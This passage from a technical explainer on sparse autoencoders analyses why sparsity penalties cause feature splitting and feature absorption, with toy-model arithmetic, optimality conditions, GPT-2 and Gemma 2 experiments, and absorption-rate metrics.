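In Dorrell's terms, inputs on the same ray from the decoder bias can share one latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, and only four fired, one for each arm. Splitting can therefore stop well before every input has its own latent, but only if the data fall on a few rays. A language model's activations vary in thousands of dimensions, and those for two passages about labradors will seldom point in exactly the same direction.

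### How much the general part matters

The "Breeds only" dictionary also produces the clusters of similar decoder directions that Bricken and colleagues found. Any two of its columns share g and have a cosine similarity of ½. The model in the example has four directions, all at right angles, so none of them form a cluster. Similar decoder columns therefore don't prove that the model itself stores a cluster of similar features.

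The shared part may be stronger or weaker than the detail. Let x = a·g + bᵢ, where a is the strength of the shared part relative to the detail. The code for x has an L1 norm of a + 1 if the dictionary has a dog latent plus breed latents, and √(a² + 1) if it has only breed latents. In the breeds-only dictionary, the cosine similarity between two breed directions becomes a²/(a² + 1).

| Strength a of the shared part | L1, dog plus breed | L1, breeds only | Saving | Cosine between siblings |
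|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.16 | 0.84 | 0.9 |

As a grows, the saving approaches 1, the whole L1 norm of a separate breed latent. At a = 3, the narrow latent represents both "dog" and the breed with only 0.16 more activation than "dog" alone would need. The pressure to split, measured by the absolute saving, is therefore greatest for sub-cases that have the most in common.

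The same arithmetic suggests why wide dictionaries make such fine distinctions. Suppose an activation has a "dog" part of strength 1 and a faint detail of strength 0.04, with λ = 0.1. A separate latent for the detail would remove a squared error of 0.0016 but add 0.004 to the penalty, so it would raise the loss. A narrow latent that combines "dog" with the detail removes the same error and adds only 0.00008, because adding a small perpendicular component to a vector barely changes its length. With enough width, an SAE can therefore lower its loss by splitting "dog" over differences too faint to justify separate latents.

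Some of those differences may be noise. Shi and colleagues describe a test from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* in which the data have only two true features. The data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure inside either cloud. At every tested penalty coefficient up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. This holds with unlimited data, so overfitting doesn't explain it. A split can therefore lower the loss without matching any real distinction in how the data were generated.

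### A gradual path from one dictionary to the other

A dictionary with a lower L1 penalty matters only if training can reach it. Starting from a "dog" latent plus breed latents, one can move a fraction s of the "dog" direction into the breed columns. On a labrador, "dog" then fires at 1 − s and "labrador" at √(1 + s²), and the reconstruction stays perfect. The L1 norm is 2 at s = 0, about 1.62 at s = 0.5 and 1.41 at s = 1, where "dog" no longer fires. The norm decreases along the whole path, so gradient descent meets no barrier there.

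Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that the L1 norm falls in this way for any strengths of the general feature and the detail, as long as reconstruction stays equally good. They trace the problem to the penalty treating each input separately. The penalty therefore doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent on labradors as on poodles.

*A is for Absorption* contains an earlier, similar proof, but in it the narrow latent's decoder column grows longer as the latent takes over the general part. In the dog example, this would reduce the L1 norm on a labrador from 2 to 1, whereas unit-length columns reduce it only to 1.41. The penalty favors the single narrow latent in both cases, but the proof overstates the saving for SAEs that fix the length of their columns. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares dictionaries within a single family and doesn't establish that the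 best dictionary overall belongs to that family.

### Counting latents gives the same result

Penalties on L0 avoid shrinkage but don't prevent splitting. With λ = 0.1 per active latent, the three dictionaries have losses of 0.77, 0.20 and 0.10, in the same order as before. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes splitting as a way of combining existing directions to reach a smaller L0. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point about a latent for "red triangle", which can replace separate latents for colour and shape.

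In a TopK autoencoder, representing a labrador as dog plus breed fills two of the available slots, while using only a breed latent fills one. Jin and colleagues explain that the SAE can use the free slot to reconstruct something else in the same input, which lowers the total error. With only one slot, dog plus breed would have to leave out either "dog" or "labrador", for a squared error of 1, while the breed latent alone would still reconstruct the labrador exactly.

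The number of active latents (L0) always falls by one, however weak the shared part is, whereas the reduction in summed activations (L1) shrinks towards zero with a. But L0 falls only at the end of the gradual path, when the "dog" latent stops activating. Halfway along, two latents are still active. Comparing L0 at the two ends therefore explains less about how training gets from one to the other than the L1 calculation does.

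The number of active latents also explains why the narrower latents overlap so little. If several breed latents fired on the same labrador, dropping "dog" would not reduce that number. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives this as the reason that the latents from a split fire on nearly separate sets of inputs.

So far, each input has contained one breed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study inputs with k narrow concepts present at once and compare a dictionary that has only the general latent with one that has only the narrow latents. The general latent fires once and leaves an error of α²k, where α is the strength of each detail. The narrow latents leave no error, but k of them fire. With an L0 penalty of λ per latent, the general latent is cheaper when

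λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

When k is 1, the denominator is zero, so no penalty is high enough for the general latent to replace the narrow ones. With two breeds present and α = 1, it replaces them once λ reaches 2. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome "absorption", although the term usually means nearly the reverse.

They also trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic data of this kind. In 12 of 16 settings, the SAEs switched between the two kinds of dictionary within one step of the predicted number of active latents. In the other four, which all had families of 16 narrow concepts, the SAEs kept a general latent alongside latents for the details. So trained SAEs can learn something like dog plus breed when many narrow concepts occur together.

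Zhang and colleagues assume that the general direction is twice as strong when two narrow concepts are present, which favours the narrow latents. If a sentence about a labrador and a poodle contained "dog" only once, as g + b₁ + b₂, the two breed latents would each add a share of g and overshoot. At λ = 0.1 with the L1 penalty, the lowest loss that breed latents alone can reach on this input is about 0.52, against 0.30 for dog plus breed. If more than about a fifth of dog inputs mixed two breeds in this way, dog plus breed would have the lower loss overall, although a wide enough dictionary could add a latent for each pair. A "dog" latent would also be useful for text about a dog of no particular breed. The sparsity penalty therefore favours dropping the general latent most strongly when the sub-cases exclude one another and cover the whole concept.

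### Till's argument and the replies to it

Till (2024), in the LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already argued that the L1 penalty encourages an SAE to learn latents for common combinations of features. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents to represent three features. The first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. Ideally, each feature would have its own latent. But the SAE may do better with one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, leaving none for the third.

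If all three features have unit strength and perpendicular directions, and λ = 0.1, the latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.059 each time the first two features occur together. Leaving out the third feature raises the loss by 0.9 each time it occurs, because this adds a squared error of 1 and removes the penalty of 0.1 for representing the feature. The combination therefore has to be at least about 15 times as common as the third feature. Frequencies in text vary by far more than that, so this condition is not hard to meet.

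Till considered two remedies, lowering λ and adding latents. Lowering λ makes the rare feature more worth representing, but it also weakens the pressure towards a sparse code, and Till doubted that a good compromise exists. There is none in the dog example, because the breeds-only code has a lower loss at every positive λ. Adding latents would make room for the third feature, but the SAE might use them for more combinations of the first two, in different proportions.

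Till then applied the argument to Bricken and colleagues' latents for "the" in various kinds of mathematical writing. They had conjectured a large set of very specific features, but Till proposed that the model might have one feature for the word "the" and others for mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra. A narrow SAE would learn the most common combination, "the" in mathematics, and a wider one could learn "the" in topology. The latents would become more specific as the SAE widened, even though the model's features had not changed.

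One reader asked how such latents could work, since a latent that detects a combination would also respond when only one of its parts was present. Another replied with an encoder for two features at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its three rows are (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with a bias of −1 on the middle row, and exactly one latent fires whether the first feature, the second or both are present. The same discussion includes a toy run with perpendicular true features in which an SAE learned none of them separately. Its author considered it a proof of concept, not enough to show that the same would happen in larger models. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reports further experiments of this kind on Till's question.

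Another commenter accepted that the objective favours splitting but thought the harm was limited, because researchers can still trace a model's computations when an SAE has split some features into smaller pieces. The commenter thought latents that mix unrelated features would be worse. Till replied that splitting may also leave rare features out of the dictionary entirely, because latents are used for common combinations of features instead.

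There was less evidence from real models. One reply compared the decoder columns of an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with random directions. Each column was much closer to its nearest, tenth-nearest and hundredth-nearest neighbours than random directions are to theirs. Till's account predicts this, but so does Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that features are densely packed.

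Till proposed a test that adds a term to the loss to penalise similar decoder columns. If the model's features are close to perpendicular, the extra term should do little harm to the reconstruction, and latents for "the" and for mathematical prose should appear separately. A commenter tried a version of this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. These changes are modest, but they come from a single quick run, and the commenter did not report whether any general latents had come back.

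## What an optimal sparse dictionary can and cannot contain

The dog example compares a few dictionaries chosen by hand. In a June 2026 preprint, Dorrell derives conditions for an optimal dictionary, and these hold for any data. This is useful because nobody knows how a language model's features are distributed.

### Dictionary learning without the encoder

Dorrell starts from the L1 loss and removes the encoder. The problem is to choose decoder columns d₁, d₂, … of unit length, a bias b and non-negative activations f₁, f₂, … for every input x, so as to minimise the average of

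‖x − b − f₁d₁ − f₂d₂ − …‖² + 2λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here, we assume a perfect encoder, which gives each input the activations that minimize its loss. A trained SAE has to compute its activations from x with one fixed matrix and a ReLU. The factor of 2 is there for convenience, so that when a latent fires alone, its activation is too weak by λ instead of λ/2.

If some small change to a dictionary lowers the loss, the dictionary isn't optimal, and training that works well should not stop at such a dictionary. We therefore look for such changes and ask which dictionaries no such change can improve.

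### A condition on every pair of latents

For two latents, the argument takes only a few lines. Let c be the cosine between their directions and m the average activation of latent 2 over all inputs. Let h be the highest activation that latent 2 reaches on inputs where latent 1 is off. Now choose a small number ε and change the code in three steps:

- Lower f₁ by εf₂ on every input, and add εd₁ to the column d₂ to make up for it.
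- Where latent 1 was off and latent 2 fires, f₁ is now negative, which the problem forbids. Raise f₁ by εh on every input, and subtract εh·d₁ from the bias.
- The column d₂ is now longer by a factor of about 1 + εc. Shrink it back to unit length and raise f₂ by the same factor.

The reconstruction is exactly the same as before, so only the penalty has changed. The average total activation changes by

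−εm + εh + εcm = ε[h − (1 − c)m]

If the bracket is negative, the loss has fallen. An optimal dictionary must therefore satisfy

1 − c ≤ h/m

The reverse change gives a lower limit of l/m on 1 − c, where l is the lowest activation of latent 2 while latent 1 is off. Usually l is zero, so this limit excludes nothing.

The condition requires 1 − c to lie between the smallest and largest activations of latent 2 on the inputs where latent 1 is off, with those activations measured in multiples of latent 2's average.

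With more latents, the line becomes a space with one axis per latent, and the stretch becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. The values of 1 − c for all the other latents form a single point that must lie inside the hull, so some weighted average of the activity seen while latent 1 is off must match all these values at once. Dorrell states the same condition with each latent's average subtracted, so the point formed by the negated cosines must lie in the hull.

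### Latents that can coexist

Since 1 − c is never more than 2, a pair passes if each latent sometimes reaches twice its own average while the other is off. Sparse latents do this easily because their averages include all the inputs on which they are off. A latent that fires with strength 1 on 1% of inputs has an average of 0.01, so each time it fires while the other latent is off, it reaches 100 times its average. Independent sparse latents therefore pass regardless of the angle between them. Even strongly correlated latents can pass if each fires without the other on a few inputs.

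If two latents are never off together, the lower limit is above zero, so their directions can't be too similar. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on small artificial datasets with different angles between the underlying directions. The trained latents meaningfully mixed the two underlying variables only where the condition predicted they would.

Mutually exclusive categories also meet the condition easily. Suppose category j occurs on a fraction qⱼ of inputs, and some inputs belong to no category. Then each category can have its own latent if, for every category k, the sum of qⱼ(1 − cⱼₖ) over the other categories j is at most 1, where cⱼₖ is the cosine between columns j and k. In the three-breed example, these cosines are all ½. If each breed has frequency q, the sum is 2 · q · ½ = q, which is far below 1 in ordinary text.

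The result changes if every input is a dog. The sum must then equal 1, but for the three columns from the example, with q = ⅓, it is only ⅓, so they are no longer optimal. The bias can now supply everything the breeds share, so each column only needs to point from their common centre to one breed. The cosine between any two of these new columns is −½, which makes the sum 2 · ⅓ · 1.5 = 1.

### Why a parent and its child cannot both stay

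Let latent 1 be "dog" and latent 2 be "labrador", and suppose "dog" fires on every dog. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so h = 0 and the condition becomes 1 − c ≤ 0. This holds only if the two directions are identical, which would make them effectively one latent. If the directions differ, the three-step change lowers the average total activation by ε(1 − c)m.

This change is the first step on the gradual path in the dog example. The general argument shows that it lowers the loss at every positive λ, for any strengths of the two concepts and whatever else the dictionary contains. The reduction is proportional to m, so training pushes a pair toward this change only weakly when the narrow concept is rare.

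Splitting removes the conflict because latents for separate breeds never fire together. The conflict also disappears if a "dog" latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on labradors. In both cases the language model may well have a feature for dogs in general. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that neural networks lack hierarchies, since this kind of dictionary learning would split a hierarchy even if the network had one.

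If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" column must include part of the "labrador" direction, even if the model represents the two concepts in perpendicular directions. In the dog example, the best direction for a single latent includes a third of each breed's detail. A pure "dog" direction is therefore not optimal even in a dictionary too narrow to split "dog" into breeds.

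### How far splitting goes

A simple test shows when another latent would help. Suppose the reconstruction of one input leaves a residual e. A new latent that points along e and fires only on that input, with a small strength t, reduces the squared error by about 2t‖e‖ and raises the penalty by 2λt, so it lowers the loss if ‖e‖ is greater than λ. Dorrell proves that no other kind of new latent needs checking. If a dictionary is a local minimum and none of its residuals is longer than λ, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

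This is a strong conclusion for a loss that can have many local minima. It relies on a result from Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008). *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* shows how dictionary learning can become a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also global, when the dictionary is very wide. Dorrell rewrites the loss in terms of the dot products between the codes of every pair of inputs. The loss is convex in these dot products, so only the limit on the number of latents can keep the problem from being convex. With N inputs, that limit has no effect once there are N(N + 1)/2 latents, or about 500 billion for a million inputs. Nobody would train a dictionary that wide, but the result also covers narrower ones because they can be padded with latents that never fire.

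In practice, the test is very hard to pass. When a latent fires in an optimal code, shrinkage leaves a residual whose component along that latent's direction is exactly λ. The residual's length is λ only if it has no other component, which requires the input to lie on the ray from the bias point in the latent's direction. A labrador activation with any further detail lies off this ray and leaves a residual longer than λ, so with a perfect encoder it would justify a latent of its own.

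Splitting therefore continues until every ray that contains data has its own latent. The exception is inputs within a distance λ of the bias point, which activate no latents. A higher λ enlarges this region but doesn't make inputs outside it share latents.

For small λ, the optimal bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs. Data that vary along a single line lie on at most two rays from this point, one in each direction. Dorrell finds that a variable needs only one latent if it is at its minimum on more than half of inputs, and otherwise needs two that point in opposite directions. This matches a result in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, where Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found opposite pairs among the latents that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2.

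### What an ordinary encoder can produce

A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a trained SAE can't always produce the ideal code. It can when the decoder columns are perpendicular, and in some other arrangements, such as the breeds-only dictionary.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives the exact limit for one ReLU latent. The latent can fire on all examples of a concept and nothing else only if the convex hull of those examples does not touch the convex hull of all other inputs. Suppose the details of three breeds cancel out, as three vectors of equal length 120 degrees apart do. A dog of no particular breed has the activation g, which is the average of the three breed activations, so no flat boundary puts g on one side and all three breeds on the other. The ideal code can contain a latent for "dog of no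 particular breed", but no single ReLU latent can implement it.

The conditions also depend on the L1 penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, the first step on the gradual path does not reduce the loss by itself. The incentive to use fewer latents remains, but neither the inequality for pairs nor the role of λ applies directly.

### A test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the conditions on an existing ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents. It had been trained on web text, using activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and an L1 penalty. On about 65,000 tokens of similar text, roughly 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the pairwise condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations. Tests of 25 latents, each against sets of up to 100 others, also found no violations.

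Another measurement suggests that this SAE is close to optimal despite its ordinary encoder. At an optimum, the residual's component along an active latent equals λ. The median of this component across latents was 2.38, close to the typical λ of 2.32 implied by the training settings.

To show that the pairwise test can fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers of the model, reading the same text.

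| Layer | Share of variance not reconstructed | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

A few latents account for much of this pattern, although Dorrell reads it as violations increasing with distance from the training layer. The same latent is the parent in 18 of the 22 violating pairs at layer 6. At layer 8 it fires on some of the first 40 tokens of a passage, but at layer 6 it fires on all of them, so any latent that fires only early in a passage becomes its child.

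Changing the text has a similar effect. The SAE had no violating pairs on English Wikipedia but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On English web text, one latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé", but on French text it fires so widely that a latent for "as" and "like" never fires without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary prose. These hierarchies come from using the SAE on unfamiliar text and did not exist in its training data.

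The results fit the theory, but the test is lenient because a pair can pass if the child fires without the parent on a single token. The test therefore detects only nearly perfect hierarchies, although merging can also lower the loss when there are exceptions. Suppose 5% of the occurrences of a narrow concept come without the general one, both concepts have unit strength and perpendicular directions, and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activation. Separate latents pass the pairwise test and have an average loss of 0.195 per occurrence of the narrow concept, ignoring shrinkage. A narrow latent that also includes the general direction lowers this to 0.163, even though it reconstructs the exceptions poorly. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

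The test also leaves out most of the dictionary, since even the lower cutoff includes only 36% of the latents. A latent for a dog breed would probably fire on far fewer than one token in 500. The experiment covers one small model, and Dorrell discloses that AI tools wrote its code.

### When an SAE does recover the true features

Two other theoretical papers identify conditions under which an SAE can find a model's true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that activations are sums of true directions with independent strengths, and that no two directions have a positive dot product. As the features become extremely sparse, the SAE with the lowest loss contains exactly the true directions. This solution is unique if the SAE has as many latents as there are features. The result holds because an input that contains any feature then almost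 always contains only one, so the SAE does not have to separate features that occur together.

These conditions are hard to meet. Dorrell notes that a space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n directions if no two can have a positive dot product, which is 1,536 for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations. Cui and colleagues also show that recovery generally fails when independent features occur together. For example, if three features point 120 degrees apart and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an SAE with the true directions gives strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. Their analysis uses a loss without a sparsity penalty and an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for the L1 problem.

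*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each of n features is active on at most 1/n of inputs. The reconstruction error is then approximately a sum with one term per feature, weighted by how often that feature occurs alone. The true features give a near-zero error if their directions overlap little. The paper's current version does not prove that only the true features minimise the approximate loss, although Dorrell cites it for that result. When there are more latents than features, other dictionaries can also reach zero error, including some that contain none of the true features.

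Sparse autoencoders can still recover true features in less extreme conditions. Tang and colleagues generated data from 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions. About ten features were active on each input, ten times as many as their theorem allows. Counting only matches with a similarity above 0.95, TopK autoencoders with 16,000 latents recovered about 85% of the true directions, while ReLU SAEs recovered none.

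A hierarchy breaks the assumption of independence. If "dog" and "labrador" were independent and each appeared on 1% of inputs, 99% of the inputs with "labrador" would lack "dog". In reality, "labrador" never occurs without "dog", so its term in the approximate loss of Tang and colleagues has a weight of zero. Their approximation also discards inputs with two or more features, which are rare under independence but include every input with "labrador". If the labrador feature is instead defined as g + b₁, it does occur without other features. Recovering the true features would then produce a dictionary of breeds with no latent for dogs in general.

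## When the general latent survives with gaps: feature absorption

In the three-breed example, breed latents could replace the "dog" latent on every input. Real text also includes mentions of dogs with no breed named, and breed latents reconstruct those inputs badly, so keeping a "dog" latent for them lowers the loss. That latent is still redundant on labradors, so the loss is lowest if it stays off for them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the result as a general latent with systematic gaps, rather than a full split. The usual name, feature absorption, comes from *A is for Absorption* and refers to the narrow latent absorbing the general direction.

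An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this pattern. A labrador's activation contains a breed detail that an unspecified dog's activation lacks. If the encoder gives that detail a negative weight, the "dog" latent turns off for labradors and stays on for other dogs, unless the details of the absorbed breeds cancel out.

### A toy model with four features

*A is for Absorption* demonstrates the effect on artificial data with four known features, each represented by a unit vector in a 50-dimensional space. The vectors are orthogonal. Feature 0 occurs on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. Each input is the sum of the vectors for the features that occur. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million such inputs.

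When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, and each latent's encoder row and decoder column both matched one feature. The researchers then changed only feature 1, making it occur only together with feature 0, though still on 5% of inputs. The SAE recovered features 2 and 3 as cleanly as before, but the other two latents changed.

| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
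|---|---|---|
| General | feature 0 occurs without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Narrow | feature 1 occurs | feature 0 and feature 1 |

The general latent now fires on 20% of inputs, although its feature occurs on 25%. As a detector, it has perfect precision and 80% recall. Its decoder column still matches feature 0 exactly, so comparing the two would not reveal the gaps. The dictionary has one latent for every feature, as it did when recovery succeeded, so a shortage of latents can't explain the gaps.

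### Why the gap lowers the penalty

The paper's proof follows the gradual path described earlier, in which the narrow latent takes over more and more of the general direction, but it also includes inputs on which the general feature occurs alone. Let g and b again be perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and for the labrador detail. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- the "dog" latent has encoder row g − δb and decoder column g;
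- the "labrador" latent has encoder row b and decoder column b + δg.

For an unspecified dog, x = g. The "dog" latent fires at 1, the "labrador" latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is g. For a labrador, x = g + b. The "labrador" latent fires at 1, the "dog" latent fires at (g − δb)·(g + b) = 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + (b + δg) = g + b. Both reconstructions are exact for every δ.

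Now let p be the share of inputs that are unspecified dogs and q the share that are labradors. The average L1 norm is

p + q(2 − δ)

It falls steadily as δ rises, so at any positive λ the loss is lowest at δ = 1, where the "dog" latent doesn't fire on labradors. The term for unspecified dogs doesn't contain δ, so the latent still fires on them.

With the toy model's frequencies (p = 0.20 and q = 0.05), the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If the decoder columns have unit length, it falls only to about 0.27.

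### Partial absorption

Features in a language model vary in strength, and few hierarchies are perfect, so the researchers relaxed the toy model's assumptions one at a time. They first let the strength of feature 0 vary around 1.

| Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Narrow latent | General latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0 |

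The narrow latent adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't adjust when only feature 0 changes. If its column has unit length, these activations imply that it supplies about 0.78 of feature 0 whenever feature 1 occurs. The general latent adds the rest and turns off when feature 0 is weaker than 0.78. The researchers call this partial absorption.

In another run, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases. The general latent fired at 1.00 when feature 0 occurred alone and at 0.67 when both features occurred. A few exceptions therefore weaken absorption but don't prevent it.

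The researchers also trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on a toy model with twelve features, including one parent and one child. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty and keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, here an average of two per input. The same absorption pattern appeared, probably because an average input contains 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents that can be active. If the parent's latent stays off whenever the child occurs, the SAE needs an average of only 1.90 active latents per input.

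### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

*A is for Absorption* returns to the first-letter task to look for absorption in a real model. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. On a sample prompt with a series of "S" words, it fired on every one except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired there instead.

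The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction to the reconstruction.

This overlap doesn't show that the model uses the "short" latent's direction to spell the word. The researchers tested that by ablation, setting one latent to zero and measuring the change in the correct letter's score relative to the average score of the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not itself alter the model's answer. Shi and colleagues report that ablating latent 1085 lowered the correct letter's relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

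When the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended mainly on the part of the "short" latent's direction that points towards "starts with S". This is strong evidence of absorption, but only for one word in one SAE. The probe is also only a stand-in for whatever feature the model uses.

### The absorption rate

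To count such cases across many SAEs, the researchers defined an absorption rate. For each letter, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the k-sparse-probe test for splitting. A clean split, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", then doesn't count as a gap.
2. Collect the words on which all main latents are silent although a linear probe on the model's activations identifies the letter correctly. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate the total from them.
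3. For each word, estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The method uses integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than running every ablation.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the linear probe identifies correctly.

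The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expected any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0, and described the cosine threshold mainly as a quick way to exclude irrelevant latents before the slower ablation step.

The rate probably undercounts absorption. It ignores words for which two or more narrow latents share the general direction, and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. For example, in the toy model with varying strengths, an input on which the general latent fires at 0.22 would not count. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, though absorption may well continue in later layers. By about layer 18, attention heads have copied the letter information from the word to the position where the model will answer, so ablating latents at the word no longer changes the answer. The rate could also overcount, since Shi and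 colleagues point out that the paper gives no estimate of false positives.

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Shi and colleagues found mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35. In the worst SAEs, the main latents missed more than a third of the words that the probe could identify, and a single narrower latent picked up each of those words instead. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. They differed greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern by layer. Shi and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs that they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs trained on the Llama model.

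Both trends fit the sparsity penalty explanation. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, each of which can replace a general latent on some inputs, and when L0 is lower, activating one fewer latent helps more.

A higher L0 reduces absorption, but it doesn't produce reliable letter latents. The best latent for a letter tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as "Z" did best at the lowest L0. No SAE's letter latents performed as well as the linear probes.

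### A score that counts partial gaps

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a measurement that works at every layer. For each word, let M be the amount of the probe direction that the main latents add to the reconstruction, and A the amount that other latents add. If M is less than the amount in the model's own activation, the word's score is

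A / (A + M)

Otherwise it is zero. The SAE's absorption score averages this value over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The toy model's input with activations 1.27 and 0.22 has A = 0.78 and M = 0.22, so it scores 0.78, but the original rate would not count it.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the score as the fraction of a concept's cases that other latents have taken over, so that three absorbed cases in ten give 30%. This is slightly simplified, because the score also counts partial absorption. Ten words that are each 30% absorbed would also give 30%.

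The new score probably overestimates absorption. At the default settings, its thresholds exclude almost nothing, so any other active latent with a positive projection onto the probe counts as absorbing, and some latents will have one by chance. The score also leaves out the causal evidence, which matters because a latent can contain the probe direction without affecting how the model spells. Figures from the two measures are therefore not comparable.

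The main trends also appear with the new measure. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Absorption fell as L0 rose. It increased with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to preserve general latents. Plain ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. However, SAEs of every width received the same amount of training data, so some of the effect of width could arise because the wider ones were less fully trained. The main comparisons use Gemma because Pythia probably represents concepts such as spelling less robustly.

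Small differences between absorption scores are hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much other SAEBench scores change when the same SAE is retested with a new random seed. Depending on the score, two single runs had to differ by 0.004 to 0.086 before the difference was reliable. The audit left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure, so no comparable noise estimate exists for it.

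Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error can mean choosing one with more absorption. *Tree SAE* compares several designs on GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another to reduce the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than the TopK baseline.

### Latents as detectors

Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent to detect a concept, for instance to monitor a model for bias or deception. People usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. These examples can show that the latent is precise, but not which inputs it misses. Someone who looked only at examples for latent 6510 would see words starting with "S" and have no reason to check whether it misses "short".

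Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with "S" and misses an arbitrary 5%. With absorption, the latent misses the same words every time. If a "dog" latent has a gap for labradors, even a long document that mentions only labradors may never activate it. A detector that missed a random 5% of mentions would cause little trouble in a long document, because it would probably catch the next mention.

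A clean split does less damage than absorption because the general concept is easier to recover. In the Gemma Scope SAE with separate latents for upper-case and lower-case "L", both are easy to find because they align well with the probe, and a detector that fires when either one fires recovers the general concept. In principle, absorption can be repaired the same way, by combining the "starts with S" latent with the "short" latent and the latents for every other absorbed word. But there may be very many such words, and their latents are hard to recognise because they mostly represent something else. Most of the absorbing latents that the researchers found had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Finding them this way also requires labelled examples, and anyone who has those can train a linear probe, which outperformed the SAE latents on this task.

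Interventions run into the same problem, since switching off the "dog" latent does nothing on a labrador input where it was already off. *A is for Absorption* tested switching off the latent for a word's first letter and turning on the one for a random other letter. In the best SAEs, from layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but the change was complete for some words and absent for others. The intervention also worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the experiment didn't isolate it as the cause.

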